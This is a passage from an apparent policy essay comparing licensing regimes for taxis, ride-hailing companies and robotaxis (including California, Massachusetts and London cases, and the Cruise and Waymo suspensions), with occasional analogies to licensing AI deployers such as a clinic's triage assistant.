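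Ireland removed its limit on taxis but kept a cap on fares. The number of taxis rose from 4,200 to 10,800 in two years and to 21,200 by 2008. The share of Dublin passengers who found a taxi within ten minutes rose from under 60% to 85%, according to *Deregulating the taxi sector*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank. Jääskeläinen and colleagues cite early research that linked deregulation in Sweden to higher prices and concerns about safety, but also later work that found gains in competition and productivity in rural areas there.

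### The case for limiting numbers

Congestion is the most natural reason for a cap, because it depends on how many vehicles are on the road. Frankena and Pautler found no published reports of worse congestion in the cities that opened entry, apart from queues at airports and stations. But none of these was a very large city with very expensive medallions, so they are weak evidence about Manhattan. Frankena and Pautler concede that a cap can prevent waste at airports if fares stay too high, since extra cabs only lengthen the queue, but they would rather lower the fares.

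The Haas Act was also supposed to improve drivers' incomes. Schaller and Gilbert make a reasonable case that abolishing the cap alone would not have helped. New York's neighbourhood car services had no limit on their numbers, and most of their drivers took home less than taxi drivers did. But the cap did not protect taxi drivers well. After the city allowed fleets to lease cabs for a flat fee in 1979, owners' income per shift, before most operating costs, rose by 72% between 1981 and 1986, while drivers worked longer days and their total pay fell by 11%.

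A city that wants to protect drivers' pay can regulate it directly. New York has set minimum pay for drivers at the largest ride-hailing companies since 2019. It has also paused most new licences for for-hire vehicles, and TLC (2026) reviews drivers' earnings when it assesses the pause.

The argument most relevant to safety comes from economists Edward Gallick and David Sisk, who argued that valuable licences help enforce the rules because owners have more to lose by breaking them. That potential loss might also deter taxi operators from acting like trucking's chameleon carriers, which re-register under new names to escape their safety records.

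Frankena and Pautler answer that the threat of losing a valuable licence works only if the regulator is willing to take it away. Chicago cab companies broke city rules by refusing passengers and leaving too many licences unused, yet they kept medallions worth more than $15,000 each. A city could instead require every operator to post a bond, a sum of money it forfeits if it breaks the rules. Leasing weakens the enforcement argument further, because the driver may not own the medallion.

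### A fitness test or a limit on numbers

A regulator can license anyone fit to hold a licence, or it can limit the number of licences. A limit can shut out qualified newcomers. New York refused the man who applied in April 1937, whatever the condition of his taxi, because the city had stopped adding cabs. Under Finland's current rules, an applicant who meets the criteria can get a licence no matter how many others already have one.

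The same distinction applies to licences for AI deployers. A health regulator might refuse to let a clinic use an AI triage assistant because no nurse is available to take over urgent cases. The regulator would be judging the clinic's fitness, and the clinic could hire a nurse and apply again. If the regulator refused because fifty other clinics already had licences, patients at this clinic would be no safer, and the fifty would have less competition. A numerical limit makes more sense when the harm comes from the total amount of an activity, as congestion does.

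A fitness test can also limit the number of licence holders if only a few large companies can afford to pass it, which is a common worry about licensing AI developers. If holders can sell their licences, the regulator would need to assess each buyer from scratch, because a clinic that bought another clinic's licence would not acquire its trained nurses.

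## What changed when ride-hailing companies held the licence?

Cities that license taxi drivers decide who is fit to carry passengers. In September 2013 California left most of that decision to ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft. Each company needed a licence and had to vet its drivers and check their cars. Most American states later passed similar laws. A regulator would do much the same if it licensed one large AI company and relied on it to check the thousands of clinics and employers using its system.

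### California's 2013 rules

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates some passenger transport as well as power and water companies. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) created a new legal category for companies that use an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars. These companies had to hold a permit, but the drivers did not. The CPUC did not limit the number of cars, and unlike truckers in the past, applicants did not have to prove that the public needed their service.

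Before a driver's first trip, the company had to run a national criminal record check and search the national sex offender database. It had to use the applicant's Social Security number as well as their name. It had to turn away anyone convicted in the past seven years of drunk driving, theft, violence, a sexual offence or certain other crimes. Drivers had to be at least 21 and have at least a year's driving history. The company or a state-licensed garage had to inspect each car every year on 19 points, including the brakes, tyres and seat belts. The company also had to carry at least $1 million of insurance per incident, whether or not the driver's own policy covered any of the claim.

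Other duties applied for as long as the company operated. If a passenger reported that a driver seemed drunk or drugged, the company had to suspend the driver promptly and investigate. The app had to show passengers photographs of the driver and of the car with its number plate. Every year the company had to report its accidents, driver suspensions and drivers' hours, and a corporate officer had to sign the reports under penalty of perjury. The CPUC could inspect the company's records, fine it or revoke its permit. But companies filed the annual reports confidentially, so outsiders could not use them to judge whether the system worked.

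A few companies are much easier to supervise than tens of thousands of part-time drivers, especially when the companies' apps record every trip. But a company earns a commission on each trip, so it loses money when it rejects a driver.

The drivers' legal status also made them harder to monitor. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ran a scheme that alerted employers when a driver had an accident, a conviction or a suspended licence. At the time, it did not let ride-hailing companies enrol drivers who were not their employees. The CPUC asked the department to change this and, until it did, required companies to check driving records every quarter. A driver could therefore lose their licence and keep driving for weeks before the company's next check.

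### Starting first and settling the rules later

The companies were already carrying passengers when the CPUC began writing these rules. Its enforcement staff had ordered Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, SideCar, to stop, and had issued them $20,000 citations for operating without authority. In 2013 the staff reached settlements that let all three continue while the commission decided what to do. Uber argued that the CPUC had no authority over it, and SideCar described itself as a technology platform, not a transport service. The CPUC disagreed because the companies made money from carrying passengers.

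The final rules drew partly on those settlements and required much of what the companies said they already did. Uber welcomed the CPUC's proposal in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) and said that uberX, its service using drivers' own cars, had followed such safeguards from the start.

Nelson's *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025) treats this history as a warning for AI policy. She argues that ride-hailing companies deliberately entered markets where the law was unclear, then claimed that their technology put them outside the existing rules, and that AI companies are now trying to set the terms of their own governance in a similar way. Wyman objects more narrowly that American regulators often gave app-hailed cars separate, lighter rules without easing the burden on taxis, even though the two compete for the same passengers. She would hold both to common standards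 unless the benefits of treating them differently outweigh the drawbacks.

California only partly fits Nelson's account. The CPUC asserted its authority fairly quickly and considered some of its rules stricter than those for other passenger carriers, but the companies secured the right to do the checking themselves.

Austin, Texas, tried to take back some of that checking. In December 2015 its city council voted to require fingerprint-based criminal record checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft gathered signatures to force a vote on replacing the council's rules with ones that did not require fingerprints, and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. In May 2016 about 56% of voters rejected the proposal, and both companies stopped serving the city two days later. Smaller companies that accepted fingerprinting carried passengers in the meantime, so it was possible to run a ride-hailing business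 under the requirement. Uber and Lyft came back a year later, when a state law without a fingerprint requirement overrode the city's rules.

Fingerprints make it harder for an applicant to use someone else's identity. The companies objected that government fingerprint files often record an arrest but not how the case ended, which can shut out people who were never convicted. Neither side could point to good evidence. A Transportation Research Board committee had noted in *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2015) a lack of careful studies on whether fingerprint checks work better than the companies' name-based checks.

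### When Massachusetts repeated the companies' checks

Massachusetts provided a better test of delegated vetting. A 2016 law added a state background check after the company's own, and in the first round the state rejected 8,206 of the 70,789 drivers it screened, or 11.6%. The Boston Globe reported that all the rejected drivers had already passed the companies' reviews (Vaccaro and Adams, 2017). Some news reports give the figure as 13%, which matches the ratio of rejected drivers to approved ones.

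Most rejections were about driving records. The Worcester Business Journal reports that 1,640 people had suspended licences, and CBS News' *Thousands Fail Background Checks For Uber, Lyft* reports that many others had held a licence for less than three years or had committed several serious driving offences. Boston Magazine's *A New Background Check Ousted Thousands of Local Uber and Lyft Drivers* also lists 958 rejected applicants with violent offences, 352 with offences of sexual abuse or exploitation, 152 with drink- or drug-driving offences and 51 registered as sex offenders.

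Some of these drivers failed because the state applied stricter standards, not because the companies had been careless. California, for example, asked for only one year's driving history. Lyft also said that Massachusetts law stopped its screening firm from looking back more than seven years, while the state could look back further. That defence poorly explains the suspended licences, because the companies could have checked whether a licence was currently suspended. Some drivers may have lost their licences after the company's review, but that would be a reason to check more often.

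Massachusetts did not publish a comparison of crashes or complaints between the drivers it rejected and those it approved, so nobody can say how much harm the second check prevented. But the state did find thousands of drivers who fell short of its standard by repeating a check it had delegated. An AI regulator could likewise recheck a sample of the customers that a licensed company had approved.

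### London's three licences

London never delegated as much. Under a 1998 law, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, separately licenses private hire drivers, their vehicles and the operators that take bookings. An operator may send only licensed drivers in licensed vehicles, and must be "fit and proper" to hold a licence. TfL can therefore remove a dangerous driver without acting against the company, and can act against the company even if every driver is properly licensed.

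In September 2017 Transport for London (TfL) refused to renew Uber's operator licence. It objected to how Uber reported serious crimes and how it obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks. It was also dissatisfied with Uber's explanation of Greyball, software that could keep officials from getting full access to the app. Earlier that year a police inspector had complained to TfL that Uber had not told the police about a driver accused of sexual assault, who went on to assault another passenger.

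Uber appealed and could keep operating in the meantime. By the time a magistrate heard the case in June 2018, Uber had accepted that TfL was right to refuse the licence. The company had appointed independent directors to its British business, limited drivers' hours and begun reporting serious incidents to the police itself. The magistrate granted it a 15-month licence, with conditions that included regular independent audits.

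TfL refused Uber a licence for the second time in November 2019, over a different failure. A change to Uber's systems had let people upload their own photographs to other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers who thought they were travelling with the driver named in the app. This happened on at least 14,000 trips, all of them uninsured according to TfL, and some of the people driving had no licence. The systems had also let some drivers whom Uber had dismissed or suspended open new accounts and carry passengers again.

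Uber tightened its document checks and introduced a system that compares a driver's face with the photograph on file. In September 2020 another magistrate found the company fit and proper "despite their historical failings" and granted it an 18-month licence. TfL renewed the licence for two and a half years in 2022.

Licensing each driver did not prevent the account fraud, because TfL checked only whether the named driver was suitable. Only Uber could readily verify that the named driver was the one in the car on a given night. The separate driver's licence still gave TfL a clear standard that the impostors failed.

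The London case also bears on whether a regulator will use its power to take a licence away. Chicago's cab companies had kept their medallions despite breaking city rules, but TfL twice refused to license Uber, which had about 40,000 drivers and 3.5 million customers in London. Both refusals led Uber to change how it worked, though it kept operating during its appeals and never had to stop. There is no good measure of whether passengers became safer as a result, so the evidence covers the company's procedures, not injuries.

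### What a company can see on every trip

Supporters of delegated licensing can argue that a company watches its drivers far more closely than any taxi inspector could. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2019), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, tested whether this monitoring affects behaviour by looking at detours in New York. They matched UberX and taxi trips that started and ended near the same intersections and ran within 15 minutes of each other. Both drivers would have faced the same traffic, so a consistently longer taxi route would suggest that the taxi driver was padding the fare.

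On airport trips with a metered fare, taxi drivers took routes 8% longer on average than Uber drivers, and the difference was larger for passengers from outside the New York area. It disappeared on short trips within Manhattan, where a detour earns little and delays the next customer, and on trips between Manhattan and Kennedy airport, where taxis charged a flat $52. Better navigation alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because it should have shortened Uber drivers' routes on the Kennedy trips too. Drivers who moved from taxis to Uber also began to take more direct routes, so the difference did not come only from which drivers each service attracted.

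Liu and colleagues credit Uber's monitoring. Passengers could follow the route on a phone, and they rated 73.5% of trips. Uber considered removing drivers whose average rating fell below 4.5 out of 5, although the risk of removal was only about 3%. It adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, while taxi passengers complained to the city about one trip in 6,356. Fare adjustments and complaints are different measures, but the gap suggests that it was much easier to object through the app.

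One of the researchers worked for Uber, which supplied the data, but the matching is careful and the pattern across different kinds of fare is hard to explain otherwise. A later version of the study found that Uber drivers also took longer airport routes when surge pricing raised the fare, so monitoring reduced the problem without removing it. A detour is unusually easy to detect, because the app records it and the passenger can see it. Ratings are much less useful for detecting worn brakes, or for predicting that a driver who behaved well on a thousand trips will attack a passenger on the next.

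### Traffic deaths

Ride-hailing could make roads safer or more dangerous. It gives people who have been drinking another way home, but it also adds traffic, since drivers circle between trips and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. In *The Cost of Convenience* (2020), Barrios, Hochberg and Yi compared American cities before and after ride-hailing arrived, using cities it reached later as controls. They estimated that its arrival increased traffic deaths by about 3%. They also found more driving, congestion and new car registrations, which makes the result easier to believe.

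Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, came to the opposite conclusion. They obtained monthly trip counts from Uber for census tracts, small areas of about 4,000 people, and combined them with federal records of every fatal crash. In words, their main equation was:

chance of a fatal crash = effect × amount of ride-hailing + tract effect + month effect + error

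The tract effect accounts for lasting differences between neighbourhoods, such as a dangerous junction, and the month effect accounts for nationwide changes, such as safer cars. Among the half of tracts with the most ride-hailing, going from none to the 2019 average reduced alcohol-related deaths by 6.1%. Anderson and Davis estimated a 4.0% reduction in all US traffic deaths. In a later version of the paper, they estimated a 5.4% reduction in areas where ride-hailing operates, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023).

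The studies probably disagree mainly because they measured ride-hailing differently. Studies based on arrival dates treat a city with a handful of Uber cars the same as one where Uber carries thousands of people every night. Anderson and Davis found that Uber's presence explained less than 3% of the variation in actual use between tracts and months. When they replaced trip counts with arrival dates in their own equation, they got eight estimates, some positive and some negative, and none statistically significant. Other studies based on arrival dates have found decreases in California and New York City and no effect across US counties.

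Trip counts are the better measure, but neighbourhoods where ride-hailing grew quickly might also have been changing in other ways that affected drunk driving. The data also left out New York City and Seattle, and Uber's staff decided what to release. A modest fall in deaths still seems more likely than a rise, particularly since the fall was concentrated at night and at weekends, when most drunk driving happens.

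Even a firm answer would not settle who should hold the licence, because these studies compare places with more and less ride-hailing rather than places that vetted drivers differently. If Uber saved lives by keeping drunk people from driving home, it might have done so whether the company or the city vetted its drivers.

### Sexual assaults and the passengers' trials

In its safety reports, Uber disclosed 5,981 reports of serious sexual assault on its American trips in 2017 and 2018, and 2,717 in 2021 and 2022. Uber provided fewer trips in the later period, but the rate per trip also fell, by about 44%. The categories run from unwanted kissing or touching to rape, and the accused was often a passenger rather than the driver. In 2025 the New York Times obtained court records showing that 400,181 trips between 2017 and 2022 had led to reports of sexual assault or misconduct. Uber replied that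 about three quarters of the reports concerned less serious conduct, such as flirting or comments about someone's appearance, and that the total was a tiny share of 6.3 billion trips.

No comparable national count exists for taxis, so we cannot tell from the figures whether ride-hailing is more or less dangerous than what it replaced. Many victims also never report an assault. Still, the figures show that the company has information about these risks that passengers and regulators lack. It also controls which driver goes to which passenger. In 2025 it began letting women in some American cities request a woman driver, a precaution that background checks and vehicle inspections could not provide.

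Uber has long argued that it is not responsible for its drivers' misconduct because they are independent contractors. Passengers have challenged that argument in thousands of lawsuits. Courts handle large groups of similar claims partly through bellwether trials, test cases that help both sides judge what the remaining claims are worth.

Uber won the first of these, in a California state court in September 2025. The jury found that the company had been negligent about passengers' safety, but that its negligence was not a substantial cause of the assault. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million in the case of Jaylynn Dean, who said that her driver raped her in 2023. The jury rejected her claims that Uber had been negligent or had designed a defective product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits*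 (2026). It held the company liable because it found that the driver was Uber's "apparent agent".

JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026) explains that a company can be liable for a contractor if the company's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that the contractor is acting for it. One of Dean's lawyers told the Associated Press that Uber spends billions to make passengers feel they are riding with Uber (Fortune, 2026). Uber said it would appeal and pointed out that the jury had not faulted its safety systems.

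The Phoenix jury made Uber pay even though it did not find that the company had neglected a precaution. Uber's lawyers said that the driver had passed several background checks, and he had received five-star ratings, according to ABA Journal's *$8.5M jury verdict awarded in Uber driver sexual assault trial*. Liability of this kind gives a company reason to look for precautions that no regulator requires, much as the old rule on lost goods did for carriers. But it doesn't show which precautions would work, and it may do little for passengers if paying claims costs less than preventing assaults.

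Uber faced almost 3,000 similar suits when the Phoenix jury returned its verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case* (2026). Plaintiffs also won the second federal trial, and Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) reported in October that Uber had settled the next case before trial. None of these outcomes binds the juries in the remaining cases.

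The contractor argument also failed in a case that did not involve assault. In 2023 an Uber driver left a woman on a freeway in Orange County, California, where a vehicle struck and killed her. Uber's defence relied partly on Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that lets app companies treat drivers as contractors. An arbitrator rejected that defence, held Uber liable for the driver's negligence, and in September 2026 ordered it to pay the woman's parents $40 million, according to CalMatters' *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (2026).

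California's licensing rules give passengers conflicting signals about whom they are dealing with. The 2013 decision required each company to disclose that it only arranges rides with private drivers, but it also required every car to display the company's sign or colours, large enough to read from 50 feet away. A passenger getting into a car with Uber's name on it may reasonably pay more attention to the sign than to the disclosure. Apparent agency depends on what the customer believes, so it applies to the company whose brand is on the service. It would be much harder to use against a company the customer has never heard of, such as the developer of the model inside a clinic's triage assistant.

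## Who answers for safety when the vehicle drives itself?

Ride-hailing laws assume that every car has a driver to vet. A robotaxi has no human driver, so there is no driving licence or criminal record to check. In the United States, the company that develops the driving software usually runs the taxi service too. It is accountable to the federal government for the vehicle and needs a state's permission to use it.

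### One driver in thousands of cars

Under American law, federal regulators have long overseen vehicle design, while states have licensed drivers and written the rules of the road. An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives the car. It is vehicle equipment, but it also does the driver's job, so London and Danks wanted regulators to approve it both as equipment and as a driver.

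*Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law review article, points out that all the cars in one company's fleet also have, in a sense, the same driver. If one robotaxi misreads a roadworks sign, the rest of its fleet may well make the same mistake, whereas other human taxi drivers may still read the sign correctly after one of them misreads it. A software update then changes the driver in every car, and can introduce new errors while fixing old ones. A system that a regulator tested in January could therefore drive rather differently by March.

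For now, it is fairly clear who is responsible for an American robotaxi. Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, develops the driving system, fits it to cars it buys from other makers, and runs the service. But in Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber, which also cleans and repairs them. If a badly maintained sensor caused a crash there, both companies would face questions about it. A model law drafted for US states deals with this by having a company declare itself the legal driver of certain vehicles. That company could be the software developer, the carmaker, a fleet operator or an insurer, if it met the law's qualifications.

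### What federal regulators check

Under a 1966 law, carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they do not need official approval for a new design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, investigates possible defects and can seek recalls.

None of the standards covers how well an automated system drives, which is what most needs checking. A company that adds its system to a car that already meets the standards can certify the result itself. It needs an exemption only if its vehicle departs from the standards. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, received one in 2025 for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. A robotaxi that meets the standards needs no exemption, even if nobody uses its steering wheel.

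NHTSA decided years ago to regulate automated driving mainly through recalls, because the technology was changing so quickly. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes. At first they had 24 hours to report a serious crash, but in 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. If the reports suggest a defect, NHTSA opens an investigation and negotiates a remedy with the company, which then declares a recall. Many companies start a recall before NHTSA investigates. The remedy is usually new software, which some companies can send to their cars wirelessly, without bringing them to a garage.

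European countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before the maker can sell it. *Regulating Robotaxis* calls the difference from the American approach real but often overstated. It gives the example of a 2022 United Nations resolution on the need to consider scientific evidence when introducing new road technologies. The Americans supported it because they thought it meant collecting data from real roads before regulating, and the Europeans because they thought it meant regulating first.

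In 2022 the EU also adopted rules for approving automated driving systems, at first for vehicles made in small numbers. Assessors examine the maker's system for managing safety as well as the vehicle, so European type approval now covers the company to some extent. Its advantage is that someone other than the maker examines the driving system before the public rides in it. But assessors cannot test a car in every strange situation it will meet, and it is mathematically hard to rule out very rare failures by testing.

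### Written statements in Arizona, permits in California

Arizona asks a robotaxi company for a plan for how police can deal with its vehicles and a written statement that the vehicles meet federal standards and the state's registration, licensing and insurance rules. The company must also state that its system can obey traffic law and can reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over, when it meets a situation it cannot handle. Arizona's regulators have no specific power to set their own safety standards for the driving system. The state can suspend a vehicle's registration if the vehicle is mechanically unsafe and endangers people, and police can fine the company for traffic offences.

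Arizona applies its ride-hailing law to the taxi service, except for rules that make sense only for a human driver. This exception removes the criminal and driving record checks, the law's main way of keeping dangerous drivers off the road. The closest replacement is the company's statement about its own software.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit:

- A testing permit allows tests with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over. Safety drivers need clean records and training.
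- A driverless testing permit requires the company to explain where and in what conditions its system can drive, how staff will monitor the cars remotely, and how police should deal with them.
- A deployment permit lets the company offer its vehicles to the public. The company must provide its testing record, including crashes, and certify that the vehicles meet industry standards for cybersecurity.

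To get any of these permits, the company must show that it could pay a $5 million court judgment. Rules introduced in April 2026 added minimum test distances, so an ordinary-sized vehicle must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before its maker can get a driverless permit. That is long enough to expose a system that copes badly with everyday traffic, but too short to measure its rate of fatal crashes, since Americans drive about 75 million miles for each one.

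A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the CPUC, the state's ride-hailing regulator. The CPUC could not use its ride-hailing category, because robotaxis have no drivers to connect passengers with, so it used an older, broader category for prearranged transport. While the DMV mainly judges the driving, the CPUC requires applicants to explain how they will protect passengers from other riders and from people outside the car, help passengers find the right vehicle and get out of it safely, let them talk to remote staff, and handle complaints.

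In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, but Waymo was the only one with a permit to deploy a robotaxi, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Most of the others may not have had a system that was ready, so these figures do not show that requiring permits kept unsafe cars off the road.

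In 2025 Tesla obtained the kind of CPUC permit that chauffeur services use and began carrying passengers around San Francisco with an employee at the wheel. The cars used "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which Tesla describes to regulators as driver assistance because a person must watch the road at all times. Under that description, the employee is the driver and Tesla does not need the permits that Waymo holds. *Regulating Robotaxis* agrees that the product is automated driving only "in aspiration". But treating the employee as the driver makes safety depend on how well a person supervises a system that usually drives correctly.

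### The test driver in Tempe

In March 2018, Uber was testing its own driving system in Arizona, using modified Volvos with safety drivers. It had moved its test cars there from San Francisco after refusing to apply for a California testing permit. One evening in Tempe, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road.

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her throughout but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, and when it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late for its braking to prevent one. The Volvo's own emergency braking did not activate because Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and when she looked up she had about one second to react.

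The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not punish anyone, blamed the driver's inattention. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers, and failure to address their tendency to become complacent while the car drove itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver, who had one second to act, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, and was the only one prosecuted over the death.

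A federal vehicle standard would have done little to protect Herzberg, since the Volvo left the factory with working emergency brakes and Uber turned them off. *Regulating Robotaxis* suggests that regulators might have prevented the crash if they had asked Uber how it monitored its safety drivers. An operator licence lets a regulator ask that kind of question. California's permit might not have been enough, though, because someone with a clean record and good training can still look at a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, but the state kept its general approach and later wrote it into law.

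### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, obtained all three DMV permits. In August 2023 the CPUC also allowed it to charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco. Within days its cars were freezing at junctions and blocking emergency vehicles, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time the DMV could formally penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

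On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. Then it began moving again and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise told regulators and the public about the first collisions but left out the dragging. When the DMV learned about the dragging, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented what happened. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's passenger permit. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal fine, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

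Cruise also recalled the software in its 950 cars in November 2023 so they would not keep driving after a similar crash. The recall may have made the next crash less harmful, but it couldn't address the company's honesty. The permit suspension addressed both problems, though only in California, and Cruise itself decided to stop driverless trips elsewhere.

An earlier case, involving Pony.ai, shows a similar difference. In 2021 one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a sign after a rounding error gave the driving system the wrong location and caused it to shut down. Pony.ai fixed the code and recalled the three affected vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the fix. California took away the company's permit after the crash. The state later reinstated a permit that required a safety driver, then suspended the company again for letting people with safety violations work as test drivers,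 a problem that a software recall could not have fixed.

### Two recalls and a freeway ban

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times, and on May 18 seven cars did the same near San Francisco, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo stopped its freeway trips and recalled 3,871 driving systems. It began updating the software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25, according to a recall summary titled *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

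The fix did not last. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) reports that NHTSA's records list at least eight more such incidents between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo issued another update. Three Waymo cars also drove into lanes that workers had coned off on Highway 101. Wilkins dates that incident to a few days after the November update, which would mean that update failed too. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to the day before the update.

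On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo said nobody had been hurt and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but it halted freeway trips in every city where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Eight days after the order, Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, to address problems with closed lanes and cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

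| Date | Step | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Cruise's driverless cars and its dealings with regulators, in California only |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars | What the cars do after a crash, in any state |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls 3,871 driving systems | How the cars detect construction zones, in any state |
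| November 11, 2026 | DMV bars Waymo from freeways | One type of road, in California only, until Waymo proves that its fix works |
| November 19, 2026 | Waymo files two recalls for 4,488 vehicles | Closed lanes and police hand signals, in any state |

In both cases the state acted first and the recall followed within about two weeks. The state could stop a dangerous activity before anybody knew how to fix the software, and a recall could then deliver the fix to every car in the country. But permits did not solve the roadworks problem either. The DMV says it had also imposed restrictions after the May incidents, and the cars entered construction zones again.

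The April 2026 rules made the freeway ban possible by letting the DMV limit a company's fleet size, hours, area or type of road, or require a safety driver. Chicago never took away the medallions of cab companies that broke its rules, and the DMV had been similarly reluctant to shut down a whole robotaxi service. A regulator is more likely to use a penalty that lets most passengers keep using the service.

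### Traffic tickets for a company

For years California law provided no clear way to ticket a car with nobody in it. When a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn at a drink-driving checkpoint in 2025, the police had no driver to fine. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company whose technology was driving. If a Jaguar using Waymo's technology broke a traffic law, Waymo would therefore receive the notice rather than Jaguar.

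The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a risk of injury. A company that doesn't can lose its permit or have it restricted.

The notice carries no set penalty. A human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and eventually loses their licence, but the California State Assembly's paper found it unclear what the DMV would do about a robotaxi company's notices. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may never learn of a notice that the company doesn't report. Even so, a record of traffic offences could warn regulators about dangerous driving before it causes a crash.

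### Britain names two responsible parties

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for how a vehicle drives from responsibility for the service that uses it. After a vehicle goes through type approval, the government decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching. Ministers must set safety principles for these decisions, aiming to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

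Every vehicle that passes must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and can face penalties if it breaks traffic law. If the vehicle can travel with nobody in charge inside, a licensed operator must also oversee it. The operator must know where its vehicles are, maintain and insure them, and take general responsibility for running them safely, much as a bus company does. Carrying passengers requires a further permit, or a licence under existing taxi or bus laws.

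In the triage example, the software firm would be the self-driving entity and the clinic would be the operator. The Act can divide the duties this neatly partly because driving is a fairly well-defined task. It is harder to say where giving medical advice ends and running a medical service begins.

The Act also deals with the problem exposed in Tempe. While an authorised system is driving, a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, though they must stay awake and take over if the system signals them to. A person using a driver-assistance system remains responsible throughout, and marketing such a system as self-driving is a crime. A company in Cruise's position could be prosecuted because the Act makes it an offence to withhold or misrepresent certain safety information.

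Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on later regulations. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect. In 2025 it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, and to bring passenger permits forward so that pilot services could start from spring 2026. Britain therefore has no evidence yet on how well its carefully designed division of responsibility works.

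### How safe are robotaxis so far?

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. In an earlier peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, its researchers also found significantly fewer crashes involving injuries or airbags than human drivers had in comparable conditions. *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that Waymo reported the data itself and that researchers can reasonably disagree about which human crash rate to compare it with, but accepts that Waymo's cars are probably safer in routine driving.

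An older independent study found a much smaller difference. In San Francisco, Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and Uber's human drivers had 15.5. The study counted all crashes, including minor ones that the law required Waymo to report but that human drivers often leave unreported, so it may well have understated Waymo's advantage.

It is too early to say much about deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would have about 2.7 fatal crashes in 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had covered by February 2026. With so few expected, a difference of one or two crashes could be luck. Waymo's record on freeways is shorter still, because it only began offering the public freeway trips in late 2025. Its figures also don't measure the safety of its competitors' cars, which use different driving systems.

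Crash rates also don't measure some of the problems that robotaxis cause. Waymo says the Highway 101 incident involved no collision, so it would not count as a crash, although driving into a construction zone could easily kill a worker. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. California now requires companies to report stranded vehicles and to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. Answering that quickly depends on having enough staff, so certifying the car could not guarantee it.

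### Is a trustworthy company a safe one?

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who co-wrote *Regulating Robotaxis* and consults for California, argues that a company's trustworthiness is the best available proxy for the safety of its vehicles. A system that handles normal traffic may still fail in unusual situations, and regulators cannot judge whether it will without years of experience on the road. The company decides what to test and when to stop, and has most of the data. London's "fit and proper" test for taxi operators rests on similar reasoning.

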